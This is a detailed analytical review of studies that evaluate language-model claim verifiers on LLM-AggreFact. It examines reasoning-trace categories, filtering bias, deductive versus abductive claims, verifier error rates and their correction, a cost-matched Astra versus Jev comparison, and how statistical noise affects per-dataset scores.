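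The traces are weak evidence about numerical reasoning, because none of the six categories is arithmetic. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the benchmark hardly tests numerical reasoning, citing the rarity of synthesis and step-by-step checking, but they define step-by-step checking as concerning procedures and sequences. Their conclusion may still be right, and the poor results of two verifiers on a separate set of arithmetic claims support it better than the traces do.

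### What the traces show

Direct matching is by far the most common strategy overall. Nuance, absence of evidence and synthesis are much less common, and step-by-step checking is rare. RAGTruth has the highest rate of step-by-step checking, about 0.9%, so at most about 220 of the 24,100 traces use it.

The datasets with the most direct matching tend to have little synthesis. Nuance and scope mismatches are more prominent in FactCheck-GPT and WiCE than in the other datasets. This is unsurprising for WiCE, because the cited pages partly support many of its unsupported claims.

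Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a high score on LLM-AggreFact mainly reflects the ability to find the relevant text and judge whether the claim follows from it. They argue that current scores therefore overestimate general verification ability, because a verifier can score well even if it combines evidence poorly.

This criticism is weaker than it may seem, because finding the relevant passage and judging whether the claim follows from it is most of a verifier's job. If the document contains the claim almost word for word, matching is the right way to check it. Matching is a problem when a verifier relies on it for claims that need something else, such as a sentence that reuses the document's words but changes who did what. The traces can't show how often verifiers make this mistake, because the filter removed every trace that ended in a wrong verdict.

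### Problems with the counts

The chart of overall results gives 27,988 cases of direct matching among 24,100 traces, which is impossible if each trace counts once. The chart may cover all 30,400 original traces, but that is hard to reconcile with how rare contradictions are in this benchmark. Direct matching would account for 92% of those traces, leaving only about 2,400 for the other five strategies. About 7,000 of the 30,400 claims are unsupported, so at least 4,600 of them would have to count as direct matches, which for an unsupported claim means that a passage contradicts it.

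More likely, one trace can count several times, perhaps once for each sentence in which the model matches a passage. If so, the chart doesn't show how many traces rely mainly on matching. A trace that quotes three passages and then combines them might add three cases to direct matching and only one to synthesis, even though the verdict depends on the combination.

Rao and Callison-Burch also don't explain how they extended the categories from the 1,000 traces that people read to the other 23,100. If they used a program or another language model, its error rate would matter, especially for rare categories. They don't report how often two readers assigned the same trace to the same category, although they acknowledge that the sorting was partly subjective.

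The percentages for individual datasets may come from the hand-read sample alone. If the 1,000 traces were spread evenly over the nine datasets that the study counts, each dataset would have about 111. One trace in 111 is 0.9%, the figure for step-by-step checking in RAGTruth, though the match could be a coincidence. If the percentages do come from the sample, the true rate in RAGTruth could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and the share of synthesis in AggreFact-CNN would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. AggreFact-CNN and FactCheck-GPT differ in the share of absence of evidence by far more than either margin.

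The study also mentions a strong correlation between benchmark performance and the prevalence of direct matching, but it gives no coefficient and does not name the verifiers. With nine datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The scores that Godbole and Jia measured on the same development claims partly test this pattern. AggreFact-CNN fits it, with a lot of synthesis and scores of only 62.3% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 63.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, well below their averages of 76.7% and 76.9%. FactCheck-GPT does not fit, because the same verifiers score slightly above their averages on it, at 77.7% and 80.0%, even though fewer than 30% of its traces can rely mainly on direct matching if more than 70% rely mainly on absence of evidence. Noticing that a short passage is unrelated to the claim is probably about as easy as finding a matching sentence.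 The scores may therefore depend more on how easy the evidence is to judge than on whether the model uses matching.

### What the filter removed

Rao and Callison-Burch kept only the traces with correct verdicts, which was a reasonable way to remove bad reasoning, particularly since they wanted to train a verifier on the traces. But the filter makes the traces seriously less reliable for describing the benchmark, because it removed about 21% of the claims, which may include many of the hardest. A small model is more likely to fail on a claim that requires combining remarks from different speakers than on one stated word for word in the document. If the filter removed many claims of the first kind, the remaining traces exaggerate the role of direct matching.

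The effect has a limit. If 80% of the 24,100 remaining claims call for direct matching and none of the 6,300 discarded claims do, direct matching would still be the right strategy for 63% of the original claims. Some of the discarded claims may also have wrong labels, in which case removing them was justified. Rao and Callison-Burch do not analyse the disagreements, so the ratio of hard claims to mislabelled ones is unknown.

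The filter probably removed a larger share of the unsupported claims than of the supported ones. In one training experiment, Rao and colleagues weighted the two labels differently to correct for their unequal numbers. If they used the standard formula, with each weight inversely proportional to the label's frequency, the weights imply that about 79% of the remaining claims are supported. Before filtering, about 77% were, assuming that RAGTruth's development claims have the same mix of labels as its test claims. On these figures, the filter removed about 27% of the unsupported claims and 19% of the supported ones.

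The losses also differ between datasets. GPT-4o-mini's error rates on each dataset are not available, but Godbole and Jia report them for GPT-4 Turbo, a larger model from the same company. If GPT-4o-mini had similar error rates, the filter removed about 35% of the claims in ExpertQA but only 11% of those in AggreFact-CNN. The traces would then cover most of AggreFact-CNN but only the easier two thirds of ExpertQA, which has the lowest scores in the benchmark.

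### Long claims and synthesis

Because AggreFact-CNN's claims are whole summaries, they average 56 words in the development set, compared with 29 or fewer in every other dataset for which *MiniCheck* gives a figure. A model that checks a three-sentence summary will usually cite evidence from three places, so its trace looks like synthesis even if each sentence has an exact match in the article.

The study's definition of synthesis covers claims whose evidence comes from more than one sentence, whether or not a verifier has to combine that evidence to reach a conclusion. Suppose a summary says that a council approved its budget, that the mayor opposed it and that the vote was five to four. A verifier can check each of these facts against a different sentence. Now suppose one paragraph of an article names Marie Duval as the founder of a company, and another says the founder grew up in Lyon.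 The claim that Duval grew up in Lyon is a single short fact, but a verifier has to combine the two paragraphs to confirm it.

One way to separate the two would be to split each claim into its facts and test whether any single sentence in the document supports each one. MiniCheck used a similar principle to build its training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined, and then a document containing both. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the document with one of the sentences left out, and MiniCheck discarded the 53% that still supported the claim. Applying the same idea to LLM-AggreFact would show how many of its claims need synthesis in the stricter sense.

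Godbole and Jia ran an experiment that comes close to this without using traces. They gave Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B each document in full, then in pieces of about 500 words, and counted a claim as supported if any one piece supported it. A claim that draws on distant parts of a document should fail more often when the document is split. The table gives the share of supported claims that the verifier rejected.

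| Source dataset | Mean document length (words) | Rejected with the full document | Rejected with the document in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 1,622 | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 930 | 9.4% | 18.0% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 990 | 8.4% | 16.2% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 558 | 6.0% | 11.8% |
| ClaimVerify | 1,874 | 9.9% | 10.2% |

The most informative comparison is between WiCE and ClaimVerify. Both pair sentences with long web pages, and their claims are similar in length (27 and 21 words). Splitting the page causes the verifier to reject another 20% of the supported claims in WiCE but almost none in ClaimVerify. Claims in WiCE evidently draw on evidence from different parts of a page much more often than claims in ClaimVerify do. The datasets therefore differ in how much they require a verifier to combine evidence, and claim length does not fully explain the difference.

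The experiment is less useful for AggreFact-CNN because its articles are short. Many fit into one or two pieces, so splitting them separates less evidence. Summaries that simply contain several facts from different parts of the article could also explain the increase from 6.0% to 11.8%. Neither the traces nor this experiment can establish that AggreFact-CNN requires more than repeated matching.

### Unsupported claims and missing evidence

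A trace can rely on absence of evidence only when the claim is labeled unsupported. A claim is unsupported if the document lacks the necessary information, and the filter ensures that the model's verdict matches the label. A dataset with few unsupported claims can therefore have few such traces, whatever reasoning its claims require.

Only 59 of AggreFact-CNN's 459 development claims are unsupported, and GPT-4 Turbo wrongly accepts 42 of them. If GPT-4o-mini did the same, the filter left 17 unsupported claims among about 410, or 4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have left 24, or 6%. In FactCheck-GPT, by contrast, 83% of the development claims are unsupported, and filtering with the verdicts of either GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 Turbo would raise that share to between 85% and 88%.

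Dividing the reported rates by these shares gives a rough idea of how often absence of evidence explains an unsupported verdict:

| | AggreFact-CNN | FactCheck-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that rely on absence of evidence | under 1% | over 70% |
| Unsupported claims after filtering (estimate) | 4–6% | 85–88% |
| Absence of evidence as a share of unsupported claims | under about 25% | over about 80% |

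Much of the contrast disappears among unsupported claims, where the rates differ by a factor of at least three, compared with at least 70 for the reported rates. This estimate assumes that the percentages are shares of traces rather than of individual steps, and for AggreFact-CNN it is based on only about 20 claims.

The remaining difference makes sense because the summarisers in AggreFact-CNN worked from the article, whereas ChatGPT wrote the facts in FactCheck-GPT without seeing the passages that the builders later retrieved. A verifier therefore mostly needs to notice small discrepancies in AggreFact-CNN and topics missing from the passages in FactCheck-GPT. The kind of checking does differ, but by much less than the gap between 1% and 70% suggests.

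A fairer comparison would report the strategies separately for supported and unsupported claims in each dataset. Rao and Callison-Burch already had the labels, so this would have required no new traces.

### How RAGTruth shapes the overall distribution

RAGTruth is the only documented addition to LLM-AggreFact's original ten datasets. Those ten have 15,080 development claims, so RAGTruth supplies about 15,300 of the 30,400 total, or half. AggreFact-CNN supplies 1.5% and FactCheck-GPT 5%.

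The reported dominance of direct matching in LLM-AggreFact therefore comes largely from RAGTruth. Most of RAGTruth's claims are sentences that a model generated from a given source text, and more than nine in ten are supported. Such sentences often restate a passage, so a high rate of direct matching is unsurprising. About 23% of the development claims are unsupported, but without RAGTruth the share would be about 39%. An analysis of the original ten datasets would probably have shown more absence of evidence and less direct matching.

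The overall distribution also weights the datasets differently from the leaderboard. Each of the eleven datasets determines 9% of a verifier's average score on the leaderboard, but the trace study pools all the claims, so larger datasets count for more. AggreFact-CNN supplies 1.5% of the claims, and half of those involve synthesis, so they add about 0.75 percentage points to the pooled distribution. With equal weights, they would add about 4.5 points. Absence of evidence in FactCheck-GPT would add at least 6.4 points instead of 3.5.

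The pooled distribution is therefore a poor basis for conclusions about what a high average score means. A verifier that could only match text might do well on half of the benchmark's claims, but those claims could count for much less than half of its score. Averaging the strategies with equal weight for each dataset would give a better picture and probably show more variety than the published chart, but it would not correct for the missing claims or the doubtful counts.

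### Sorting claims by the reasoning they need

Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, classify the claims themselves, before any model tries to verify them. Their benchmark, RECV, contains 1,500 claim-evidence pairs, 500 from each of three datasets. VitaminC is based on Wikipedia, CLIMATE-FEVER consists of climate claims from the internet, and PHEMEPlus pairs social media rumours with news articles.

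Nine doctoral students decided whether each claim-evidence pair requires deduction or abduction. In deduction, the verdict follows directly from the evidence. For example, a claim refers to 148 passengers and crew on a crashed plane, and the evidence gives 144 passengers and six crew, a total of 150. In abduction, the evidence is incomplete and the reader has to choose the most plausible explanation. For example, a claim says that climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal, and the evidence describes long seasons on Neptune but does not mention Pluto. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues consider the claim supported because Pluto is near Neptune and probably has similar seasons.

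They then tested Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now old, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. The next table shows error rates averaged over the three models and both kinds of prompt.

| Dataset | Abductive claims | Deduction: verdict only | Deduction: with reasoning | Abduction: verdict only | Abduction: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 5.8% | 11.3% | 9.3% | 30.6% | 33.3% |
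| CLIMATE-FEVER | 20.4% | 10.5% | 14.9% | 31.5% | 46.2% |
| PHEMEPlus | 7.2% | 20.1% | 20.0% | 43.1% | 46.3% |

The models' error rate is at least twice as high on abductive claims as on deductive ones in every dataset, so the mix of claims affects the overall error rate. Without written reasoning, the models get about 15% of CLIMATE-FEVER's claims wrong. They would get about 12% wrong if only 5.8% of its claims were abductive, as in VitaminC, and the error rate on each type stayed the same. The proportions in RECV partly reflect how Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues selected the claims, since they used text similarity to find more abductive ones.

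Classifying claims in advance avoids several problems of the trace study. The category does not depend on a model's explanation, and claims that models get wrong stay in the analysis. But people find the categories hard to apply. The three students in each group labelled the same 100 pairs. On Bennett's S, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random choices would give, their agreement was 0.75 for VitaminC, 0.67 for PHEMEPlus and 0.56 for CLIMATE-FEVER.

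Even the agreement score of 0.75 on VitaminC could arise without the students recognising the same abductive claims. It corresponds to agreement on at most 88% of the pairs, and two people who independently called a random 94% of the pairs deductive would agree on about 89%. The trace study reports no agreement figure, which is a significant gap because it asks its readers to distinguish six categories instead of two.

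RECV's results also don't transfer directly to LLM-AggreFact. RECV includes only claims that the evidence supports or refutes, so it has no counterpart to the cases of missing evidence that dominate FactCheck-GPT. It also applies a looser standard of support than LLM-AggreFact. A verifier that follows LLM-AggreFact's convention should reject the claim about Pluto, because the document discusses only Neptune, but RECV would count that rejection as an error. Of the 102 abductive claims in CLIMATE-FEVER, 88 are labeled "supported", so some of the models' apparent reasoning failures may come from demanding stronger evidence than the annotators did.

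### Whether a trace reflects how the model decided

The trace study assumes that the steps a model writes down are the steps that lead to its verdict. One of its examples raises doubts about this. The document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F, and the claim is that water boils at 100°C. In the trace, the model wrongly equates 100°C with 100°F, then contradicts this by equating 100°C with 212°F, and still correctly concludes that the claim is supported.

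This trace comes from the small verifier that Rao and Callison-Burch trained on GPT-4o-mini's traces. GPT-4o-mini itself may make fewer such mistakes, but the filter would not have caught them, because it compares only the final answer with the label. Rao and colleagues report that the 100 traces they inspected by hand were accurate. If they found no errors, the overall error rate is probably below 3%. But they inspected only about 11 traces per dataset, so the rate in any one dataset could be as high as about 24%.

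An accurate trace may still misrepresent how the model decided. A model could accept a claim because its wording resembles the document's, then write a sensible explanation that cites the right passage. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B averages 77.4% on the leaderboard without writing any reasoning, so written reasoning is not necessary for a good score.

For some models, writing the steps affects the verdict. Rao and colleagues trained two versions of the same small model on the same claims, one with the traces and one with only the answers. The version that writes its reasoning scores 78.1%, and the other 57.5%. Before training, asking the same model to reason step by step lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%. These results show that training on traces can make a large difference, but not that any particular step determines the verdict.

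Written reasoning also had mixed effects in RECV, reducing errors on VitaminC's deductive claims by about two points but increasing errors on CLIMATE-FEVER's abductive claims by almost 15. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues found that the models' explanations resembled those written by people, especially for deductive claims, but the models often failed to use them to reach the right verdict. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

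A more direct test would alter one step of a trace, let the model continue from there and check whether the verdict changes. If replacing a quoted passage with an irrelevant one rarely changed the verdict, the category "direct matching" would describe how the model justifies its verdict rather than how it reaches it. Rao and Callison-Burch did not run such a test, so their six strategies describe GPT-4o-mini's explanations more reliably than they measure the reasoning each dataset requires.

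## Comparing verifiers dataset by dataset

Verifiers' verdicts on the same claims show where they differ more directly than their explanations do. Two studies make such comparisons, and each includes a pair of verifiers with nearly equal average scores but different errors. In both pairs, one verifier accepts claims more readily than the other. However, most of the differences on single datasets in the second study could be due to chance, because many of its scores depend on fewer than ten unsupported claims.

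### Two verifiers with nearly the same average

In January 2025, Godbole and Jia compared five verifiers on the claims in LLM-AggreFact's development set, which they divided into fourteen datasets. The verifiers were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and two smaller MiniCheck models. All five date from 2024 and newer models have outperformed them, so their scores are a poor guide to current verifiers. The study is still useful because it gives both error rates for every verifier on every dataset.

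The two best verifiers were Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, averaging 77.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo, averaging 76.2%. Recomputed over the fourteen datasets, their averages are 76.7% and 76.9%, so their order is uncertain.

Godbole and Jia checked whether the two verifiers reject the same claims. For each dataset, they divided the number of claims that both reject by the number that at least one rejects. This overlap is below 50% on five of the fourteen datasets and below 65% on nine. If each verifier rejects 100 claims, an overlap of 50% means that about 67 of those claims are rejected by both. A developer who reads the rejected claims to learn what a chatbot gets wrong would see a noticeably different set of errors with each verifier.

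The overlap tends to be lowest where few claims are unsupported, partly because differences in how many claims the verifiers reject limit how high it can be. On AggreFact-CNN, GPT-4 Turbo rejects about 26 of the 459 development claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 42. Even if Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected every claim that GPT-4 Turbo did, the overlap would be only 62%.

The next table shows how similar scores can come from different errors.

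| Source dataset | Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 53.1% | 60.8% |
| ExpertQA | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 53.2% | 66.8% | 60.0% |
| FactCheck-GPT | GPT-4 Turbo | 74.4% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 64.7% | 90.7% | 77.7% |
| AggreFact-CNN | GPT-4 Turbo | 97.8% | 28.8% | 63.3% |
| AggreFact-CNN | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 94.0% | 30.5% | 62.3% |

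On ExpertQA, the two verifiers have almost the same balanced accuracy, but each one's TPR is close to the other's TNR. GPT-4 Turbo is generally more lenient, passing more of the supported claims on thirteen of the fourteen datasets and more of the unsupported claims on ten.

The balance between TPR and TNR depends even more on the dataset than on the verifier. GPT-4 Turbo catches 29% of the unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN and 86% of those in FactCheck-GPT. For both verifiers, the two rates differ by more than 20 points on seven of the fourteen datasets. Users therefore cannot expect a verifier's error rates on one kind of text to hold for another.

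### Estimating how often a system makes errors

Developers often run a verifier over a system's output to estimate the share of unsupported claims. If the true share is $p$, the share that the verifier rejects is:

$$\text{rejected share}=p\times\text{TNR}+(1-p)\times(1-\text{TPR})$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the error in the estimate:

$$\text{rejected share}-p=(1-p)\times(1-\text{TPR})-p\times(1-\text{TNR})$$

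The first term counts false alarms and the second counts missed errors. The estimate is right if the two cancel, which can happen even with a poor verifier.

On TofuEval-MediaS, GPT-4 Turbo scores 68.5% and the smaller MiniCheck-RoBERTa 68.8%. GPT-4 Turbo rejects only 3.7% of the supported claims but misses 59.3% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa rejects 25.1% and misses 37.3%. Human annotators found about 19.5% of the claims unsupported. The formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo will underestimate this share by about 9 points and MiniCheck-RoBERTa will overestimate it by about 13. Godbole and Jia measured almost the same average errors over the six systems that wrote the summaries.

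The lowest error rate among the six systems indicates how much room for improvement is left. The best system gets 18.6% of its claims wrong according to the human labels. The lowest rate is 6.3% with GPT-4 Turbo as the verifier, which is 12.3 points too low, and nearly 30% with MiniCheck-RoBERTa, which is 11.2 points too high. A team using GPT-4 Turbo might conclude that the problem is close to solved, while a team using MiniCheck-RoBERTa might think that even the best system gets almost a third of its claims wrong.

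The errors are larger for whole summaries, which count as faulty if they contain even one unsupported sentence. According to the annotators, 37.5% of the best system's summaries are faulty. The lowest rates according to the two verifiers are 19.2% and 58.7%.

Whether a verifier overestimates or underestimates a system's error rate also depends on the true rate, meaning the share of the system's claims that are unsupported. If their TPR and TNR stayed the same as on TofuEval-MediaS, GPT-4 Turbo would estimate the error rate correctly when it is about 6%, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa when it is about 40%. Each verifier would overestimate lower rates and underestimate higher ones.

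RAGTruth shows the overestimation clearly. In its question-answering subset, annotators rejected 3.6% of the claims by Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21.0% and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 26.2%, so most of their rejections must have been false alarms, even though both have a balanced accuracy of 78.0% on this subset.

Rankings of systems are more reliable than estimated error rates, but they also contain mistakes. On the eight datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%. In these cases, the verifiers either found a statistically significant difference where the human labels show none or missed one that the labels do show. Neither verifier reversed a significant difference.

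### Correcting the estimates

A developer who knows a verifier's TPR and TNR can solve the first formula for $p$:

$$p=\frac{\text{rejected share}-(1-\text{TPR})}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1}$$

Godbole and Jia tested a correction of this kind on Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. They measured the verifier's rates on one system's labelled claims, then used those rates to correct the estimates for five other systems. They compared this with two ways of using the first system's claims to choose the verifier's threshold. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimates, in percentage points, over all choices of the first system.

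| RAGTruth subset | No correction | Corrected with TPR and TNR | Threshold chosen to match the known error rate | Threshold chosen for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction made the estimates worse on three of the four subsets. One problem is that measuring TNR requires unsupported claims, and good systems produce few of them. Godbole and Jia advise against using the system with the fewest errors to measure TNR.

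Choosing the threshold so that the verifier rejects the right share of one system's claims improved the error-rate estimates on all four subsets. Choosing it for the highest balanced accuracy made every estimate worse. Balanced accuracy can rise when a verifier catches a few more unsupported claims, even if it also raises many false alarms. The best threshold for the leaderboard can therefore give poor estimates of how often a system makes errors.

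### Differences within a dataset

A score for one dataset is still an average over different kinds of claims. ExpertQA, where every verifier does badly, includes answers that GPT-4 wrote from search results and answers that it wrote unaided, with search results attached afterwards.

| How GPT-4 produced the answers | Rejected by annotators | Rejected by GPT-4 Turbo | Rejected by Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
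|---|---|---|---|
| From search results | 11.7% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| Unaided, with search results attached later | 22.1% | 52.8% | 74.8% |

The verifiers' estimates are within about 5 points of the annotators' for the first kind of answer but more than 30 points higher for the second. A company that checks answers written from retrieved documents could therefore be too pessimistic if it relied on the overall ExpertQA score. The larger gap may exist because the verifiers are too strict on the second kind or because the labels are too lenient.

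### A frontier model against a much cheaper one

Do Rosario and Atef compared two newer models in 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Jev. Astra is a large general-purpose model from OpenAI. Jev is a "decision model" from TypeSafe that chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for each, without writing text. Checking 1,000 claims costs about $8.93 with Astra and $0.05 with Jev, a 187-fold difference.

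Both models judged the same 495 development claims, 45 from each of the eleven datasets. Their macro averages are 73.83% for Astra and 73.27% for Jev. The 95% interval for this 0.56-point difference runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's, which is too wide to establish either that one model is more accurate or that they are equally good.

The table gives the scores by dataset. The last column has Jev's published scores on the full test set, which Hobbs and Hinson copied from the leaderboard.

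| Source dataset | Supported claims in sample | Unsupported claims in sample | Astra | Jev | Jev on the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 38 | 7 | 68.8% | 48.7% | 67.2% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 18 | 27 | 63.0% | 67.6% | 75.5% |
| ClaimVerify | 37 | 8 | 85.6% | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| ExpertQA | 37 | 8 | 46.1% | 60.5% | 59.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 7 | 38 | 67.5% | 64.8% | 77.0% |
| LFQA | 21 | 24 | 81.8% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
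| RAGTruth | 41 | 4 | 87.8% | 92.7% | 87.0% |
| Reveal | 11 | 34 | 80.5% | 72.9% | 90.9% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 39 | 6 | 71.2% | 61.5% | 74.5% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 38 | 7 | 79.1% | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| WiCE | 10 | 35 | 80.7% | 87.9% | 83.9% |

Jev leads on six datasets and Astra on five. Astra is 20.1 points ahead on AggreFact-CNN, and Jev is 14.4 points ahead on ExpertQA. The eleven gaps total 75.5 points regardless of direction, but leads on each side offset each other. This leaves Astra 6.1 points ahead in total, so its average over the eleven datasets is 0.56 points higher.

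The largest gap between Astra and Jev is on AggreFact-CNN, and a few different verdicts could have removed it. The scores and the numbers of claims imply that Astra caught three of the dataset's seven unsupported claims and Jev caught none, while Jev accepted one more supported claim than Astra did. The two models' strengths may therefore differ less than these figures suggest.

### Which kind of error each model makes

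Do Rosario and Atef also report the false-verification rate, the share of unsupported claims that a verifier passes. They pool all 198 unsupported claims in the sample to compute it, and find a rate of 23.2% for Jev and 14.1% for Astra.

The evidence for this difference is much stronger than the evidence for any difference in accuracy. Both models pass 24 of the unsupported claims, Jev alone passes another 22, and Astra alone passes 4. If the two were equally lenient, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would occur about once in 2,000 samples. The difference remains significant after correcting for the study's thirteen tests, and its 95% interval is 4.5 to 13.6 points.

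Any verifier can lower its false-verification rate by rejecting more claims, so Astra's lower rate does not make it the better verifier overall. Astra wrongly rejects about 79 of the 297 supported claims, and Jev about 54. If only 10% of a user's claims were unsupported and the verifiers' error rates stayed the same, Astra would catch about 9 more unsupported claims than Jev in every 1,000 claims but wrongly reject about 76 more supported ones.

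The false-verification rate also depends on the benchmark's composition. It pools unsupported claims from all the datasets, so datasets with more of these claims count for more. FactCheck-GPT, WiCE, Reveal, AggreFact-XSum and LFQA supply 158 of the 198 unsupported claims, or 80%. RAGTruth supplies only four, and both models caught all of them, so the comparison is almost no help in choosing the safer model for text like RAGTruth's.

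### How the metric changes the winner

The choice of metric decides which model comes out ahead on the same 495 verdicts.

| Metric | Astra | Jev | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro average of balanced accuracy | 73.83% | 73.27% | Astra |
| Pooled balanced accuracy | 79.6% | 79.3% | Astra |
| Raw accuracy | 78.4% | 79.8% | Jev |
| Macro F1 | 78.2% | 79.1% | Jev |
| Matthews correlation | 0.581 | 0.582 | Jev |

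Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the two labels. Matthews correlation measures how closely the verdicts follow the human labels.

Raw accuracy favours Jev because 60% of the claims in the sample are supported. Jev calls 58.4% of the claims supported and Astra only 49.7%, so Jev gains more correct verdicts on supported claims than it loses on unsupported ones. Its lead is only seven claims (it is right on 41 where Astra is wrong, and wrong on 34 where Astra is right), which could easily be chance. An author could still declare either model the winner by choosing a suitable metric.

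Small changes in the procedure also reversed the order of the two models. Jev's instructions listed naming the wrong entity as a reason to reject a claim, but Astra's first prompt did not. With that prompt Astra scored 73.06%, slightly below Jev. Do Rosario and Atef corrected the prompt and ran Astra again, and its score rose to 73.83%, above Jev's. An earlier run of Jev on the same claims had scored 72.44%, so Jev's score varied between runs by more than the final difference between the models.

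### Limits of the comparison

Do Rosario founded and leads CustomGPT.ai, a company whose product includes claim verification, and Atef works there. They acknowledge a commercial interest in cheap verification, and they released all the predictions and prompts so others can check the comparison.

A more important limit is that the prompt required a one-word answer with no reasoning. By OpenAI's count, Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens in 407 of the 495 calls. Raising the effort setting increased the score only to 74.11%, but the instruction stayed the same and the median was just 21 reasoning tokens. The study therefore shows how Astra performs as a quick classifier. A prompt that allowed Astra to check each part of the claim might give a better result.

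### How much of a breakdown is noise

The smallest group of claims in Do Rosario and Atef's sample is the four unsupported ones from RAGTruth. Changing the verdict on one of them moves the TNR on that dataset by 25 points, its balanced accuracy by 12.5 and the macro average by 1.1, about twice the difference between Astra and Jev. This happened between the two runs of Jev, which missed one of the four claims in the earlier run and scored 79.0% on RAGTruth, compared with 92.7% in the later one.

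The standard error measures the typical size of the chance variation in a score. For balanced accuracy on $n_s$ supported and $n_u$ unsupported claims, it is approximately:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_s}+\frac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{n_u}}$$

The full test set of AggreFact-CNN has 501 supported and 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore's TPR there is 95.0% and its TNR is 57.9%, so:

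$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.950\times0.050}{501}+\frac{0.579\times0.421}{57}}\approx\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.0001+0.0043}\approx 3.3\text{ points}$$

Almost all of the standard error comes from the 57 unsupported claims, so adding more supported ones would hardly help. Halving it would take about 228 unsupported claims. At the current rate of one unsupported summary in ten, annotators would have to label more than 2,200 summaries to find that many.

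With the same TPR and TNR for each dataset, Do Rosario and Atef's 45-claim samples have standard errors ranging from about 4 points on Reveal to 10 on TofuEval-MediaS. Gaps of 5 or 10 points between two models are therefore unsurprising, even though both judged the same claims.

Two models with the same balanced accuracy on every dataset could easily produce gaps that total 75.5 points. Astra and Jev give different verdicts on 75 of the 495 claims. If these disagreements fall evenly across the datasets and each model is equally likely to be right, a rough calculation shows that the eleven gaps would add up to about 65 points on average, and totals between 50 and 80 would be common.

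Jev's scores on the full test set support this. They differ from its scores in the sample by an average of 8.7 points per dataset, more than the average gap of 6.9 points between Jev and Astra. On AggreFact-CNN, Jev's score rises from 48.7% in the sample to 67.2% on the full test set, close to Astra's score in the sample. Noise may not fully explain these differences, because Jev's published average of 78.7% is just above the 95% interval for its average in the sample (68.5% to 77.9%). The leaderboard uses different claims, and its result may come from a different prompt.

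Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting results by domain instead of as a single aggregate. This is useful only if each domain has enough claims with each label. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a study that uses Jev to detect failures in other models, has a problem similar to that of the RAGTruth sample, because its multi-turn version of RAGTruth has only 12 positive cases.

Balanced sampling reduces the problem without more labelling. When Hobbs and Hinson tested a general-purpose frontier model on part of the benchmark, they drew 272 test claims from each dataset, split as evenly as possible between supported and unsupported. This gives RAGTruth about 136 unsupported claims, compared with about 21 in a random sample of the same size. Even so, they treat differences of 2 to 3 points on a single dataset as noise.

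### What holds for current models

Few studies compare current verifiers on the same claims. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that researchers had tested decision models only one at a time or on other tasks. The leaderboard partly fills this gap with scores on the full test set. The next table gives the range of scores for the six systems with the highest published averages, as Hobbs and Hinson recorded them in November 2026. All six are decision models. The standard errors use GauntletScore's TPR and TNR and should be similar for verifiers with similar rates.

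| Source dataset | Unsupported test claims | Standard error (points) | Range of the six systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 57 | 3.3 | 63.9–67.8% |
| WiCE | 247 | 2.3 | 82.7–87.1% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 172 | 2.0 | 72.4–75.3% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 150 | 1.9 | 79.7–83.7% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 273 | 1.8 | 75.5–78.6% |
| ClaimVerify | 299 | 1.5 | 71.4–78.6% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 1,190 | 1.2 | 77.0–80.8% |
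| ExpertQA | 731 | 1.0 | 59.0–60.6% |
| LFQA | 790 | 0.7 | 82.7–89.2% |
| Reveal | 1,310 | 0.7 | 88.6–91.6% |
| RAGTruth | 1,269 | 0.4 | 87.0–90.5% |

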